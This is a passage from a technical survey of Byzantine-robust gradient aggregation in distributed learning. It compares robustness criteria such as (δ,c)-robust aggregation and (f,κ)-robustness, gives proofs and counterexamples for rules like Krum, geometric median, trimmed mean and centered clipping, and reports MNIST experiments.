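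The expectation covers the random draws of the honest vectors and any random choices that the rule makes. Because the workers in the definition are fixed, a proof may apply $\rho^2$ only to workers chosen before the draw. Suppose each of 95 honest workers independently sends 10 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise. Two workers chosen in advance have an expected squared distance of 1.98, but in 62% of rounds at least one of the 95 sends 10, which puts some pair at a squared distance of 100. Krum chooses its output after seeing the vectors, so even an honest output can be much farther than $\rho$ from the others.

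The 2021 definition allows the rule to take $\rho$ as an input. In practice, $\rho$ changes throughout training while $\delta$ stays the same, and in the convergence analysis $\rho$ depends on the true gradients of past rounds, which the server can't observe. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore defined an agnostic robust aggregator in the 2022 version of their bucketing paper. It must meet the same bound and may take $\delta$ as an input, but not $\rho$.

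### Why CWMed, GM and Krum fail

In the earlier example, where 51 honest workers send $-1$ and 50 send $+1$, all three rules return $-1$ instead of the mean, about $-0.01$, a squared error of 0.98. With no Byzantine workers the permitted error is zero, so the rules exceed it for every choice of $c$.

The failure persists when there are a few attackers. In the running case, let 48 honest workers picked at random send $-1$, the other 47 send $+1$, and the five Byzantine workers send $-1$. The three rules again return $-1$, with a squared error of 0.98, and $\rho^2$ is about 2. The bound then requires $c$ to be at least 9.7. With one Byzantine worker in 1,000, the same construction requires a $c$ of at least about 500. A large enough $c$ exists for each $\delta$ above zero, but no single $c$ works for all of them, because the error of these rules stays proportional to $\rho^2$ as $\delta$ shrinks.

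The trimmed mean avoids this problem. If it drops five values at each end of the list of 101, it averages 46 values of $-1$ and 45 of $+1$ and returns $-0.011$. When $\delta=0$, it drops nothing and equals the plain average.

Two-valued data may look contrived, so Karimireddy and colleagues also give a smooth example with a single peak. Honest workers draw numbers above 1 with density $3x^{-4}$, which has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. The median is about 1.26, and adding more workers does not bring it closer to the mean. This failure is much milder than the one with two-valued data. The squared error is $0.038\rho^2$, which is within the bound $c\delta\rho^2$ for $c=0.8$ at $\delta=0.05$, but at $\delta=0.001$ the bound requires $c=38$. How badly a median-type rule fails therefore depends on how lopsided or divided the honest vectors are.

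### Two tests on MNIST

Real gradients can be divided in this way. In the 2021 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, after removing images so that each digit was half as common as the one before. They shuffled the images and split them among 16 honest workers, each of which computed its gradient on one image at a time. CWMed, GM and Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common digits. Centered clipping, a rule described below, and the trimmed mean were not limited to this accuracy.

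Larger batches would solve that problem, because the workers there had the same kind of data. The 2022 version of the bucketing paper reports two tests of the harder case, in which workers hold different data. The first had no attacker and either 20 workers (main text) or 24 (appendix). Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the images by digit before dividing them, so each worker saw only a few digits. The second test had 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. These five carried out a mimic attack, in which they all copied the vector of one honest worker. The table gives the percent accuracy on test images, averaged over three runs.

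| Rule | No attacker, similar data | No attacker, different data | Mimic attack, similar data | Mimic attack, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.79 | 98.75 | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| GM | 98.62 | 82.60 | 92.92 | 78.93 |
| CWMed | 97.72 | 80.36 | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 93.16 | 91.53 |

The drop in the no-attacker test has two causes, differences between the workers' data and class imbalance, and the experiment does not separate them. The workers with different data also had unbalanced classes, with the most common digit 500 times as frequent as the rarest, while the workers with similar data had balanced classes. In the unbalanced set, the two most common digits make up 75% of the images and the three most common make up 87.5%. A model that had learned little beyond those digits would therefore reach 80% to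 90% accuracy.

The mimic test used balanced data, so imbalance can't explain its results. The attackers spend roughly the first pass through the data finding the direction in which honest vectors vary most, then copy the worker whose vector lies farthest along it. The server can't filter them out because each sends exactly what an honest worker sends. The attack harms Krum most, probably because identical copies lower one another's scores, so Krum tends to return the gradient of a single worker whose data contains very few digits.

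The average does well here only because this attack does it little harm. If 5 of 25 workers copy one honest worker, the average moves a fifth of the way from the honest mean to the copied vector. The results also vary between runs, with a reported spread of 9 percentage points for GM and 7 for Krum under the mimic attack. The large gaps between the average and the three median-type rules are still convincing, but the ranking among those three isn't, since Krum comes first of them in one test and last in the other.

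### Error of order δρ² is unavoidable

A criterion can require exact recovery at $\delta=0$, but no rule can meet one that also requires the error to shrink faster than $\delta$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations.

In one situation, all workers are honest, and each independently sends $\rho/\sqrt\delta$ with probability $\delta/2$ and 0 otherwise. Each message then has expected value $\rho\sqrt\delta/2$, and the expected squared distance between two fixed workers' messages is just below $\rho^2$. In the other situation, every honest worker sends 0, and as many Byzantine workers send $\rho/\sqrt\delta$ as workers would have sent it by chance in the first. They can do this whenever that number is at most $\delta n$, which happens at least half the time. The server then receives the same list in both situations, but the correct answers differ by $\rho\sqrt\delta/2$,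 whose square is $\delta\rho^2/4$.

The theorem states a lower bound of $\delta\rho^2$, but this proof shows only that the expected squared error is at least about $\delta\rho^2/32$, because a rule could return the midpoint between the two answers and the lists match only about half the time. The order is still right, which is what matters for the form of the criterion. The bound doesn't depend on the number of workers, so adding workers without changing the Byzantine fraction doesn't lower it.

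For an agnostic rule, the earlier list of 95 zeros and 5 ones gives a sharper lower bound on $c$. If the ones are Byzantine, $\rho=0$ and the rule must return exactly 0. If they instead come from five honest workers picked at random, returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0028, while $\rho^2$ is 0.10. Every agnostic certificate for 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, must therefore have $c\ge0.55$. A rule given only the bound $\rho^2\le0.10$ could return the midpoint of the two possible honest means, and the list would then imply only $c\ge0.14$.

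### Centered clipping

The rule that Karimireddy and colleagues designed to meet their definition starts from a guess $v$ of the honest mean. It shortens every input's difference from $v$ to a length of at most $\tau$, the clipping radius, and moves $v$ by the average of the shortened differences:

$$v\leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-v)\min\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\Big).$$

The server can repeat this step. By default it takes one step per training round and starts from the previous round's output.

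A small radius limits the attack, since each Byzantine worker can move the result by at most $\tau/n$, but it also shortens honest vectors far from $v$, which biases the result. If all honest vectors lay within $\rho$ of a known point, the server could clip to $\rho$ without changing any of them, and the squared error would be of order $\delta^2\rho^2$, better than the criterion requires. But a bound on the expected squared distance doesn't rule out rare, long honest vectors, such as those of length $\rho/\sqrt\delta$ in the impossibility proof, so the radius must also grow like $\rho/\sqrt\delta$. At $\delta=0$ the radius is infinite and the rule becomes the average.

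By the theorem, if $\delta\le0.1$ and the honest vectors are independent and identically distributed, then after $l$ steps from a starting point $v_0$

$$\mathbb{E}\|v_l-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le3\,(9.7\delta)^l\,\mathbb{E}\|v_0-\bar{x}_S\|^2+4000\,\delta\rho^2 .$$

With enough steps, centered clipping is thus a (δmax,c)-robust aggregator with $\delta_{\max}=0.1$ and $c=4000$. One step is enough if the starting point's expected squared error is at most $\rho^2$. To set the radius, the server needs $\delta$, $\rho$ and a bound $B^2$ on that error. Because it needs $\rho$, centered clipping is not agnostic, and Karimireddy and colleagues leave open the problem of adjusting the radius automatically. In their tests without worker momentum, they fixed the radius at 10, a value that does not come from the theorem.

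Anyone relying on this certificate should know two things about its proof. It covers a two-stage procedure, which iterates on a random two-thirds of the inputs and then takes one step with the remaining third. Karimireddy and colleagues believe that the simpler procedure has similar guarantees but do not prove it. The printed radius is also too large for the constants that follow it. The proof gives

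$$\tau^2=\frac{4(1-\delta)}{\sqrt3\,\delta}\Big(4\rho^2+\frac43B^2\Big),$$

and with this value, for $\delta$ near 0.1, the error bound grows from step to step instead of shrinking. Replacing the factor $4/\sqrt3$ by $\sqrt3/2$ balances the two sources of error and yields the stated constants. In the running case with $B=\rho$, the corrected radius is $9.4\rho$ and the printed one $15.3\rho$.

The constant 4,000 in the bound for centered clipping is so large that the guarantee has little practical value. At $\delta=0.05$, it permits a squared error of $200\rho^2$, whereas a randomly chosen honest vector would have a squared error of about $\rho^2/2$. GM fails the criterion but has a far smaller proven bound at that $\delta$. The argument that Karimireddy and colleagues apply to GM after bucketing gives $2.2\rho^2$ when used on the raw inputs. The bound for centered clipping is lower than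 GM's only when fewer than about one worker in 2,000 is Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize the constant, and the MNIST results suggest that the rule performs much better than its bound. Still, if we know only that a rule meets the criterion for some $c$, we know how its error scales as $\delta$ shrinks, but we need the value of $c$ to bound the error at a given $\delta$.

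CWMed, GM and Krum can also meet the agnostic definition if the server first applies bucketing, which averages the inputs in random groups.

### Averaging over pairs

Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, replaced the bound on every pair by a bound on the average over pairs:

$$\frac{1}{|S|(|S|-1)}\sum_{i,j\in S}\mathbb{E}\|x_i-x_j\|^2\le\bar\rho^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|F-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le c\,\delta\,\bar\rho^2 .$$

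As before, a rule that does not need to know the spread is called agnostic. A bound on every pair implies the same bound on the average, so any rule that meets this version also meets the earlier one with the same $c$.

The two measures can differ greatly on a particular list of inputs, although Gorbunov and colleagues describe the change as very subtle. In the earlier example of 94 honest workers who send 0 and one who sends 1, $\rho^2$ is 1, but the average over pairs is $2/95$, or about 0.021, so the averaged version's limit on the error is 47.5 times smaller.

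For most rules, a short argument closes this gap. Suppose the output of $F$ does not depend on the order of its inputs, and we randomly shuffle the honest vectors among the honest workers. The output and the honest mean stay the same, but any two fixed workers now hold two randomly chosen honest vectors, so their expected squared distance equals the average over all pairs. Therefore, if $F$ satisfies the fixed-pair version, it also satisfies the averaged bound with the same $c$. Because shuffling makes the honest vectors dependent, the argument requires a definition that allows dependence. The 2022 definition, as stated, allows it, but the 2021 definition does not.

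The averaged form fits the usual heterogeneity assumption better. With 95 honest workers, a heterogeneity bound of $G^2$ keeps the average squared distance over pairs below $2.03G^2$, but the squared distance between two particular workers can still reach $190G^2$. The convergence proof in the bucketing paper bounds the distance between workers drawn at random, then applies a definition stated for fixed pairs. Gorbunov and colleagues avoid this mismatch and prove that bucketed Krum, GM and CWMed also meet the averaged version.

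Most recent work that uses this criterion averages over pairs. Yang and colleagues still used the fixed-pair form in 2023, but for identically distributed data, where the choice makes no difference. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) adopts the averaged definition as a generalization of the two earlier ones. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which adapts an optimizer that orthogonalizes momentum, averages over pairs because its heterogeneity assumption does not bound the distance between individual workers. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) calls the (δ,c) definition quite common in the literature.

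The average over pairs is also a multiple of the honest variance. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) uses the identity

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2=\frac{|S|-1}{2|S|}\cdot\frac{1}{|S|(|S|-1)}\sum_{i,j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\|^2$$

to turn an (f,κ)-robustness certificate into one of this kind, with $c$ just under $\kappa n/(2f)$. Other recent papers state their results in terms of honest variance from the start. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) does so in a unified analysis of training, and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) translates older (δ,c) results into that form in order to compare them with its own.

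## Checking error against honest variance: (f,κ)-robustness

Both criteria so far treat the honest vectors as random and bound expected values. But a server receives one particular list of vectors in each round, and a bound on the expectation still allows large errors in some rounds. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues proposed a deterministic criterion that bounds the error on every list the server could receive.

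### Measuring error against the diameter

A rule $F$ is (f,λ)-resilient averaging if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ workers,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|\le\lambda\max_{i,j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\| .$$

The maximum on the right is the diameter of the honest vectors, the largest distance between any two of them. Both sides are distances, whereas the other error bounds in this field use squared distances. The inequality involves no loss function, learning rate or probability distribution, so anyone can check a rule against it without considering training.

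A single list of input vectors can show that a rule fails the criterion. Comparative gradient elimination (CGE), for example, drops the $f$ longest vectors and averages the rest. Suppose the 95 honest workers all send the same non-zero vector $u$ and the five Byzantine workers send 0. CGE drops five copies of $u$, keeps the five zeros and returns $\frac{90}{95}u$. The honest diameter is zero, so no $\lambda$ can make the bound large enough to allow this error. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore exclude CGE. They also exclude centered clipping, because it needs a starting guess with a known error bound. MDA, CWTM, CWMed, GM, mean-around-median and a variant of Krum all meet the criterion for some $\lambda$ whenever $f<n/2$.

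The diameter depends only on the two most distant honest vectors, which is its weakness. In a scaled version of the earlier example, 94 honest workers agree and one sends a vector at distance $D$ from theirs. The squared diameter is $D^2$, but the honest variance is only about $0.0104D^2$.

The unusual worker moves the honest mean by only $D/95$, or about $0.011D$, so a server that ignored this worker would make an error of that size. But the $\lambda$ that Farhadkhani and colleagues prove for MDA, $2f/(n-f)$, allows an error of $0.105D$, ten times as much. With 995 honest workers instead of 95, the variance would fall to about $0.001D^2$, while the diameter would still be $D$.

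For 95 vectors, the squared diameter is between about 2 and 190 times the variance. The ratio is near 2 when all pairs are equally far apart, and reaches 190 when two vectors lie at opposite ends and the other 93 sit halfway between them. A bound based on variance is therefore never much weaker than one based on the diameter, and it is far stronger when only a few honest workers are unusual.

### The definition and its 75 million conditions

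Allouah and colleagues made this change in *Fixing by Mixing*. For $f<n/2$, a rule $F$ is (f,κ)-robust if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ workers,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2 .$$

The constant $\kappa$ is a robustness coefficient of $F$.

The bound has to hold for every $S$ because the output depends only on the list, and the honest inputs can't be identified from it. For each candidate set $S$, the output must lie in a ball around $\bar{x}_S$ whose radius is $\sqrt\kappa$ times the standard deviation of the vectors in $S$. In the running case there are 75,287,520 such balls, and the same output must lie in all of them.

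The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 from the introductory example give only five balls, one for each possible Byzantine worker. For each case, the table shows the relative error (squared error divided by honest variance) of the median, which returns 3, and of MDA, which returns 2.5.

| Byzantine value | Honest mean | Honest variance | Relative error, median | Relative error, MDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
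| 100 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 27.25 | 1,764.7 | 0.333 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 27 | 1,777.5 | 0.324 | 0.338 |
| 3 | 26.75 | 1,789.7 | 0.315 | 0.329 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 1,801.3 | 0.307 | 0.320 |

MDA is exact if the worker who sent 100 is Byzantine, but the criterion depends on the worst row, where the median does slightly better than MDA. Any $\kappa$ must be at least 0.333 for the median and at least 0.347 for MDA. Other lists may raise both lower bounds.

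The definition fixes the size of $S$ at $n-f$, but it also covers rounds with fewer attackers. Suppose there are 100 workers, the server sets $f=5$, and only three workers are Byzantine. The inequality then holds for every set of 95 among the 97 honest workers. Averaging it over all these sets gives a bound with the same $\kappa$ for the mean and variance of all 97. This works because the squared distance to the overall mean is at most the average squared distance to the subset means, and the average variance of the subsets is no larger than the variance of the whole. Fewer attackers do not tighten the bound, because $\kappa$ depends on the $f$ the server chose.

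### The smallest coefficient any rule can have

The list of zeros and ones that showed why some error is unavoidable also gives an exact lower bound on $\kappa$. Let $n-f$ workers send 0 and $f$ workers send 1.

Suppose first that the ones are Byzantine. All honest vectors are then 0 and their variance is 0, so an (f,κ)-robust rule must return exactly 0, however large $\kappa$ is.

Now suppose that $f$ of the workers who sent 0 are Byzantine, and that $n>2f$. The honest set contains $f$ ones and $n-2f$ zeros. With $p=f/(n-f)$, its mean is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is $p^2$ and

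$$\kappa\ge\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)}=\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{f}{n-2f} .$$

In the running case, the squared error is 0.0028 and the variance is 0.0499, so $\kappa\ge5/90\approx0.056$. Multiplying every number by a fixed unit vector extends the proof to any dimension.

The same list shows that Byzantine workers must be a minority. If $2f\ge n$, a set of $n-f$ workers can consist entirely of ones, so the rule would have to return both 0 and 1, whatever $\kappa$ is.

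Randomization does not help. Even if the bound has to hold only on average over the rule's random choices, the expected squared error for the all-zero honest set must still be 0, so the rule returns 0 with probability 1.

Farhadkhani and colleagues had used this list in 2022 to prove $\lambda\ge f/(n-f)$ for their own criterion. The two lower bounds are similar when $f$ is small, but the gap between them grows as $f$ approaches $n/2$. For 100 workers, the bounds are as follows:

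| Byzantine workers $f$ | Lower bound on $\lambda$ | Lower bound on $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.053 | 0.056 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 24.5 |

With 49 Byzantine workers, the second honest set contains 49 ones and two zeros. Its diameter is still 1, but its variance is only 0.038, so returning 0 is a very large error relative to how closely the honest workers agree. The coefficient $\lambda$ does not reflect this, because two dissenting workers are enough to keep the diameter large.

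When $f$ stays clear of $n/2$, the lower bound on $\kappa$ is of order $f/n$. This is the benchmark for calling a rule order-optimal.

### From a proved coefficient to κ*

The definition does not assign a rule a unique coefficient. A rule that is (f,1)-robust is also (f,2)-robust and (f,100)-robust, and the $\kappa$ in a paper is whatever value its proof reached. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define the robustness coefficient as the smallest constant that works:

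$$\kappa^\star(F)=\sup\ \frac{\|F-\bar{x}_S\|^2}{V_S} .$$

Here $V_S$ is the honest variance, and the supremum runs over all lists of $n$ vectors and all sets $S$ of $n-f$ workers. If all vectors in $S$ are equal and $F$ returns their common value, the ratio is 0/0. Setting it to $-\infty$ removes that case from the supremum. If they are equal but $F$ returns another value, the ratio and $\kappa^\star$ are both infinite, as happens with CGE. A rule is (f,κ)-robust exactly when $\kappa\ge\kappa^\star$, so any $\kappa$ for which robustness has been proved is an upper bound on $\kappa^\star$.

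The proved values of $\kappa$ therefore do not determine which of two rules is better, because they depend on the proof as well as the rule. With 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the 2023 proof gives $\kappa=6.33$ for Krum, and Bareilles and colleagues lowered this to 6.15 by choosing a better constant in one inequality. The proved value for GM is 4.46, but this does not show that GM is better than Krum, because both could have a $\kappa^\star$ close to 1. Ranking two rules requires an upper bound for one that lies below a lower bound for the other. CWTM and Krum meet this requirement, since CWTM has a proved $\kappa$ of 0.35 and a particular list shows that Krum's $\kappa^\star$ is at least 1.07.

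Lower bounds on $\kappa^\star$ are much easier to obtain than upper bounds, because a single list with a single choice of $S$ gives a lower bound, while an upper bound needs an argument that covers every list and every choice of $S$. A computer search for damaging inputs can therefore raise the lower bound but cannot certify a rule. The exact $\kappa^\star$ is still open for GM, CWTM and CWMed.

Allouah and colleagues call their coefficients tight in the sense that no proof could improve their order of magnitude. Bareilles and colleagues call the same analysis loose because its constants can be improved. Both are correct, but the constant matters to someone with 100 workers, because Krum's $\kappa^\star$ could then be anywhere from 1.07 to 6.15.

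Even an exact $\kappa^\star$ would describe only the worst list, which may never occur in training. Bareilles and colleagues call theirs "an" optimal notion of robustness, since one might want a rule to have properties other than closeness to the honest mean.

### Where total variance is too generous

The honest variance sums the honest vectors' spread over all $d$ coordinates. But an error points in a single direction, and spread in other directions does little to justify it. For a model with millions of parameters, the difference between the total spread and the spread in the error's direction is large.

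Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, encountered this problem because their workers add Gaussian noise to every coordinate to protect their data. They introduced a stricter criterion, (f,κ)-robust averaging, which requires for all inputs and all $S$ that

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le\kappa\,\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_S),\qquad \Sigma_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}(x_i-\bar{x}_S)(x_i-\bar{x}_S)^\top .$$

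Here $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the honest vectors. For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top\Sigma_Sv$ is their variance along $v$, and the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_S)$ is the greatest variance along any direction. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the $\lambda$ of resilient averaging.) The honest variance is the trace of $\Sigma_S$, the sum of its eigenvalues. In one dimension the two measures are equal, so the lower bound $f/(n-2f)$ applies to the stricter criterion too. Because the two criteria have such similar names, anyone quoting a $\kappa$ should state which spread measure it refers to.

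Suppose the 95 honest vectors are independent noise with variance 1 in each of a million coordinates. Their total variance is about 990,000, but the largest eigenvalue of their empirical covariance matrix is about 10,700. At $\kappa=0.352$, (f,κ)-robustness allows the output to be 590 away from the honest mean, while the stricter criterion allows 61. For comparison, the honest mean is itself about 103 away from the true mean.

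A simple attack shows that the gap is real, not just an artifact of the proofs. If the five Byzantine workers send a huge number in every coordinate, CWTM drops those five values and the five lowest honest ones. In each coordinate it returns the average of the 90 highest honest values, which exceeds the honest mean by about 0.11. Over a million coordinates, these errors combine to a distance of about 110 from the honest mean. CWTM therefore cannot satisfy the stricter criterion with $\kappa=0.352$, even though it is proved to be (f,κ)-robust with that coefficient.

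Both Allouah and colleagues and the later *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) state that moving from one criterion to the other can increase $\kappa$ by a factor of up to $d$, because the trace of a $d\times d$ matrix can be $d$ times its largest eigenvalue. For large models this is far too pessimistic. The covariance matrix of $n-f$ vectors has at most $n-f-1$ non-zero eigenvalues, so the factor is at most the smaller of $d$ and $n-f-1$. With 95 vectors, for example, $\kappa$ grows by a factor of at most 94, even if $d$ is in the billions. This agrees with the 2025 paper's result that, under privacy noise, the training error bound for CWTM is worse by a factor of $n$.

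### Rules that meet the stricter criterion

Allouah and colleagues designed smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), which resembles MDA, for this criterion. SMEA searches all subsets of $n-f$ inputs for the set $S^*$ whose covariance has the smallest maximum eigenvalue, and returns the average of $S^*$.

The proof compares $S^*$ with an arbitrary honest set $S$. Let $q$ be the number of workers in $S^*$ but not in $S$, which is at most $f$. Removing the common members from both averages gives

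$$\Big(1-\frac{q}{n-f}\Big)(\bar{x}_{S^*}-\bar{x}_S)=\frac{1}{n-f}\Big[\sum_{i\in S^*\setminus S}(x_i-\bar{x}_{S^*})-\sum_{i\in S\setminus S^*}(x_i-\bar{x}_S)\Big].$$

The next step is to project both sides onto a unit vector $v$ before bounding anything. The right-hand side then contains at most $2f$ numbers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of their sum is at most $2f$ times the sum of their squares. That sum of squares is at most $n-f$ times the variance of $S^*$ along $v$ plus $n-f$ times the variance of $S$ along $v$. Neither variance exceeds $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_S)$, because SMEA chose $S^*$ to have the smallest top eigenvalue. The square of the right-hand side is therefore at most $\frac{4f}{n-f}\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_S)$. Choosing $v$ along the error and dividing by the square of the factor on the left gives

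$$\kappa=\frac{4f}{n-f}\Big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big)^2 ,$$

or 0.235 in the running case, about four times the lower bound. A proof that bounded whole distances instead of projections would end with the trace.

SMEA is slow because it has to compute a top eigenvalue for every subset it searches, and with 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, there are 75 million subsets. Filter, an earlier method from robust statistics, is much faster. It finds the direction of greatest variance, reduces the weights of inputs that lie far out along it, and repeats until the greatest variance falls below a threshold. But the server has to set this threshold from an upper bound on the honest vectors' top eigenvalue, and the error guarantee scales with that bound instead of the true eigenvalue. Filter therefore does not meet the criterion, for much the same reason that centered clipping is not an agnostic robust aggregator.

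The covariance bound-agnostic filter (CAF), from Allouah and colleagues in 2025, removes the threshold. It keeps reducing weights until their sum falls below $n-2f$, then returns the weighted average from the round with the smallest top eigenvalue. Each round reduces at least one weight to zero, so CAF stops after about $2f$ rounds. Its coefficient is

$$\kappa=\frac{6f}{n-f}\Big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big)^2 ,$$

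which is 0.352 in the running case. This is algebraically identical to the coefficient that Allouah and colleagues proved for CWTM in 2023, but CAF achieves it against the largest eigenvalue, while CWTM's applies to the total variance. The exact version of CAF still takes time of order $f(nd^2+d^3)$, which is impractical for large models. In their experiments, on a network with 431,080 parameters, Allouah and colleagues approximate the top eigenvector, which reduces the time to order $fnd\log d$. They state without a detailed proof that the approximate version has the same guarantee up to constants, so the figure of 0.352 applies only to the exact version.

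## Computing the coefficient and ranking the rules

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proved coefficients for CWTM, Krum, GM and CWMed that depend on $n$ and $f$ only through the ratio

$$r=\frac{f}{n-2f},\qquad\text{for which}\qquad 1+r=\frac{n-f}{n-2f}.$$

This $r$ is also the smallest $\kappa$ that any rule can have, about 0.056 when 5 of 100 workers are Byzantine. The proofs use the honest variance $V$ and the deviation $e_i=x_i-\bar{x}_S$ of input $i$ from the honest mean. They rely on the facts that the honest deviations sum to zero and that their squares sum to $(n-f)V$.

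### Proving a coefficient for the trimmed mean

Both sides of the (f,κ) inequality are sums of squares over the $d$ coordinates, so if a coordinate-wise rule satisfies the inequality for lists of single numbers, adding the $d$ inequalities proves it for vectors with the same $\kappa$. This reduction removed a factor that grew with the number of model parameters. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues measured the error against the honest diameter, which cannot be written as a sum over coordinates, and their coefficient for CWTM contains the factor $\min\{2\sqrt{n-f},\sqrt d\}$. In the running case, that factor is 19.5 for any model with at least 380 parameters.

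So let the inputs be numbers, sorted as $x_1\le\dots\le x_n$. CWTM averages the middle block $K=\{f+1,\dots,n-f\}$. Because the honest deviations sum to zero,

$$(n-2f)\big(\mathrm{CWTM}-\bar{x}_S\big)=\sum_{i\in K}e_i=\sum_{i\in K\setminus S}e_i-\sum_{i\in S\setminus K}e_i .$$

The sum over $K\setminus S$ covers the Byzantine values that survived the trimming, at most $f$ of them. The sum over $S\setminus K$ covers the honest values that CWTM discarded, at most $2f$.

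The honest deviations cannot be large, since their squares add up to at most $(n-f)V$. For the surviving Byzantine values the proof uses a pairing. Suppose $q$ of them survived. Then at most $f-q$ Byzantine values are among the $f$ largest, so at least $q$ of the $f$ largest are honest, and likewise at least $q$ of the $f$ smallest. Assign to each survivor its own discarded honest value from the top and another from the bottom. The survivor lies between these two, so it is no farther from $\bar{x}_S$ than the farther of them. Hence

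$$\sum_{i\in K\setminus S}e_i^2\le\sum_{i\in S\setminus K}e_i^2 .$$

The two sums in the error contain at most $3f$ terms together. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared difference is at most $3f$ times the sum of all their squares, which the pairing bounds by $6f(n-f)V$. Dividing by $(n-2f)^2$ gives

$$\kappa=\frac{6f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}=6r(1+r),$$

or 0.35 in the running case.

### Krum, GM and CWMed

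The proof for Krum covers the $n-f$ variant. Let $s(x)$ be the average squared distance from $x$ to its $n-f$ nearest inputs, itself included. Krum returns the input with the lowest score, so its score is at most the average score of the honest inputs. An honest input's $n-f$ nearest inputs are at least as close to it, on average, as the members of $S$ are. Therefore

$$s(\mathrm{Krum})\le\frac{1}{(n-f)^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\|^2=2V .$$

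A low score means that the output is close to its neighbors, and at least $n-2f$ of those neighbors belong to $S$. If $x$ is the output and $x_j$ is one of these honest neighbors, then

$$\|x-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le2\|x-x_j\|^2+2\|x_j-\bar{x}_S\|^2 .$$

Summing this inequality over $n-2f$ honest neighbors gives $(n-2f)\|x-\bar{x}_S\|^2$ on the left and at most $4(n-f)V+2(n-f)V$ on the right, so the coefficient is $6(1+r)$, or 6.33 in the running case. Bareilles and colleagues replaced the two factors of 2 in the inequality with $1+\alpha$ and $1+1/\alpha$ and chose the best $\alpha$, which lowers the 6 to $(1+\sqrt2)^2\approx5.83$ and the coefficient to 6.15.

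For GM, let $y$ be the output. By the triangle inequality, an honest input is at distance at least $\|y-\bar{x}_S\|-\|e_i\|$ from $y$, and a Byzantine input at distance at least $\|e_i\|-\|y-\bar{x}_S\|$. Add these bounds over all $n$ inputs. The total distance from $y$ to the inputs cannot exceed the total distance from $\bar{x}_S$, because $y$ minimizes that total. The Byzantine terms $\|e_i\|$ then cancel, however large they are, which leaves

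$$(n-2f)\,\|y-\bar{x}_S\|\le2\sum_{i\in S}\|e_i\|\le2(n-f)\sqrt V .$$

Squaring gives $\kappa=4(1+r)^2$, or 4.46 in the running example. GM and the median are the same in one dimension, so the coordinate-wise reduction gives CWMed the same coefficient.

### Why three of the rules cannot go below a constant

As the Byzantine fraction approaches zero, the coefficient for CWTM falls to zero, but the coefficients for GM and CWMed fall only to 4, and Krum's falls only to 6. Better proofs could lower the limits of 4 and 6, but not to zero. Allouah and colleagues show this with the earlier list of honest workers split between $-1$ and $+1$. With that list, $\kappa$ for these three rules must be at least $94/96\approx0.98$ in the running case and at least $1/3$ for any $n$ and $f$.

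Bareilles and colleagues use a slightly more damaging list for Krum. In the running case, 49 workers send 1 and 51 send 0. Choose $S$ to contain all 49 ones and 46 of the zeros, so that the five Byzantine workers sent 0. The unnormalized Krum score is 44 for a zero and 46 for a one, so Krum returns 0. The honest mean is $49/95$, and the squared error divided by the honest variance is

$$\frac{49/95}{46/95}=\frac{49}{46}\approx1.07 .$$

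CWMed and GM also return 0, the majority value, so the same lower bound applies to them. This bound is $(n-2)/(n-2f+2)$ for even $n$ and $(n-1)/(n-2f+1)$ for odd $n$. With one Byzantine worker among 1,000, any certificate for these rules must have $\kappa\ge0.998$, although the universal lower bound is only 0.001.

### An order that changes with f/n

The table gives the coefficients from the 2023 paper for 100 workers and four values of $f$.

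| Rule | Proved $\kappa$ | $f=5$ | $f=30$ | $f=36$ | $f=45$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any rule | $r$ | 0.056 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 4.5 |
| CWTM | $6r(1+r)$ | 0.35 | 7.9 | 17.6 | 148.5 |
| GM, CWMed | $4(1+r)^2$ | 4.46 | 12.3 | 20.9 | 121 |
| Krum | $6(1+r)$ | 6.33 | 10.5 | 13.7 | 33 |

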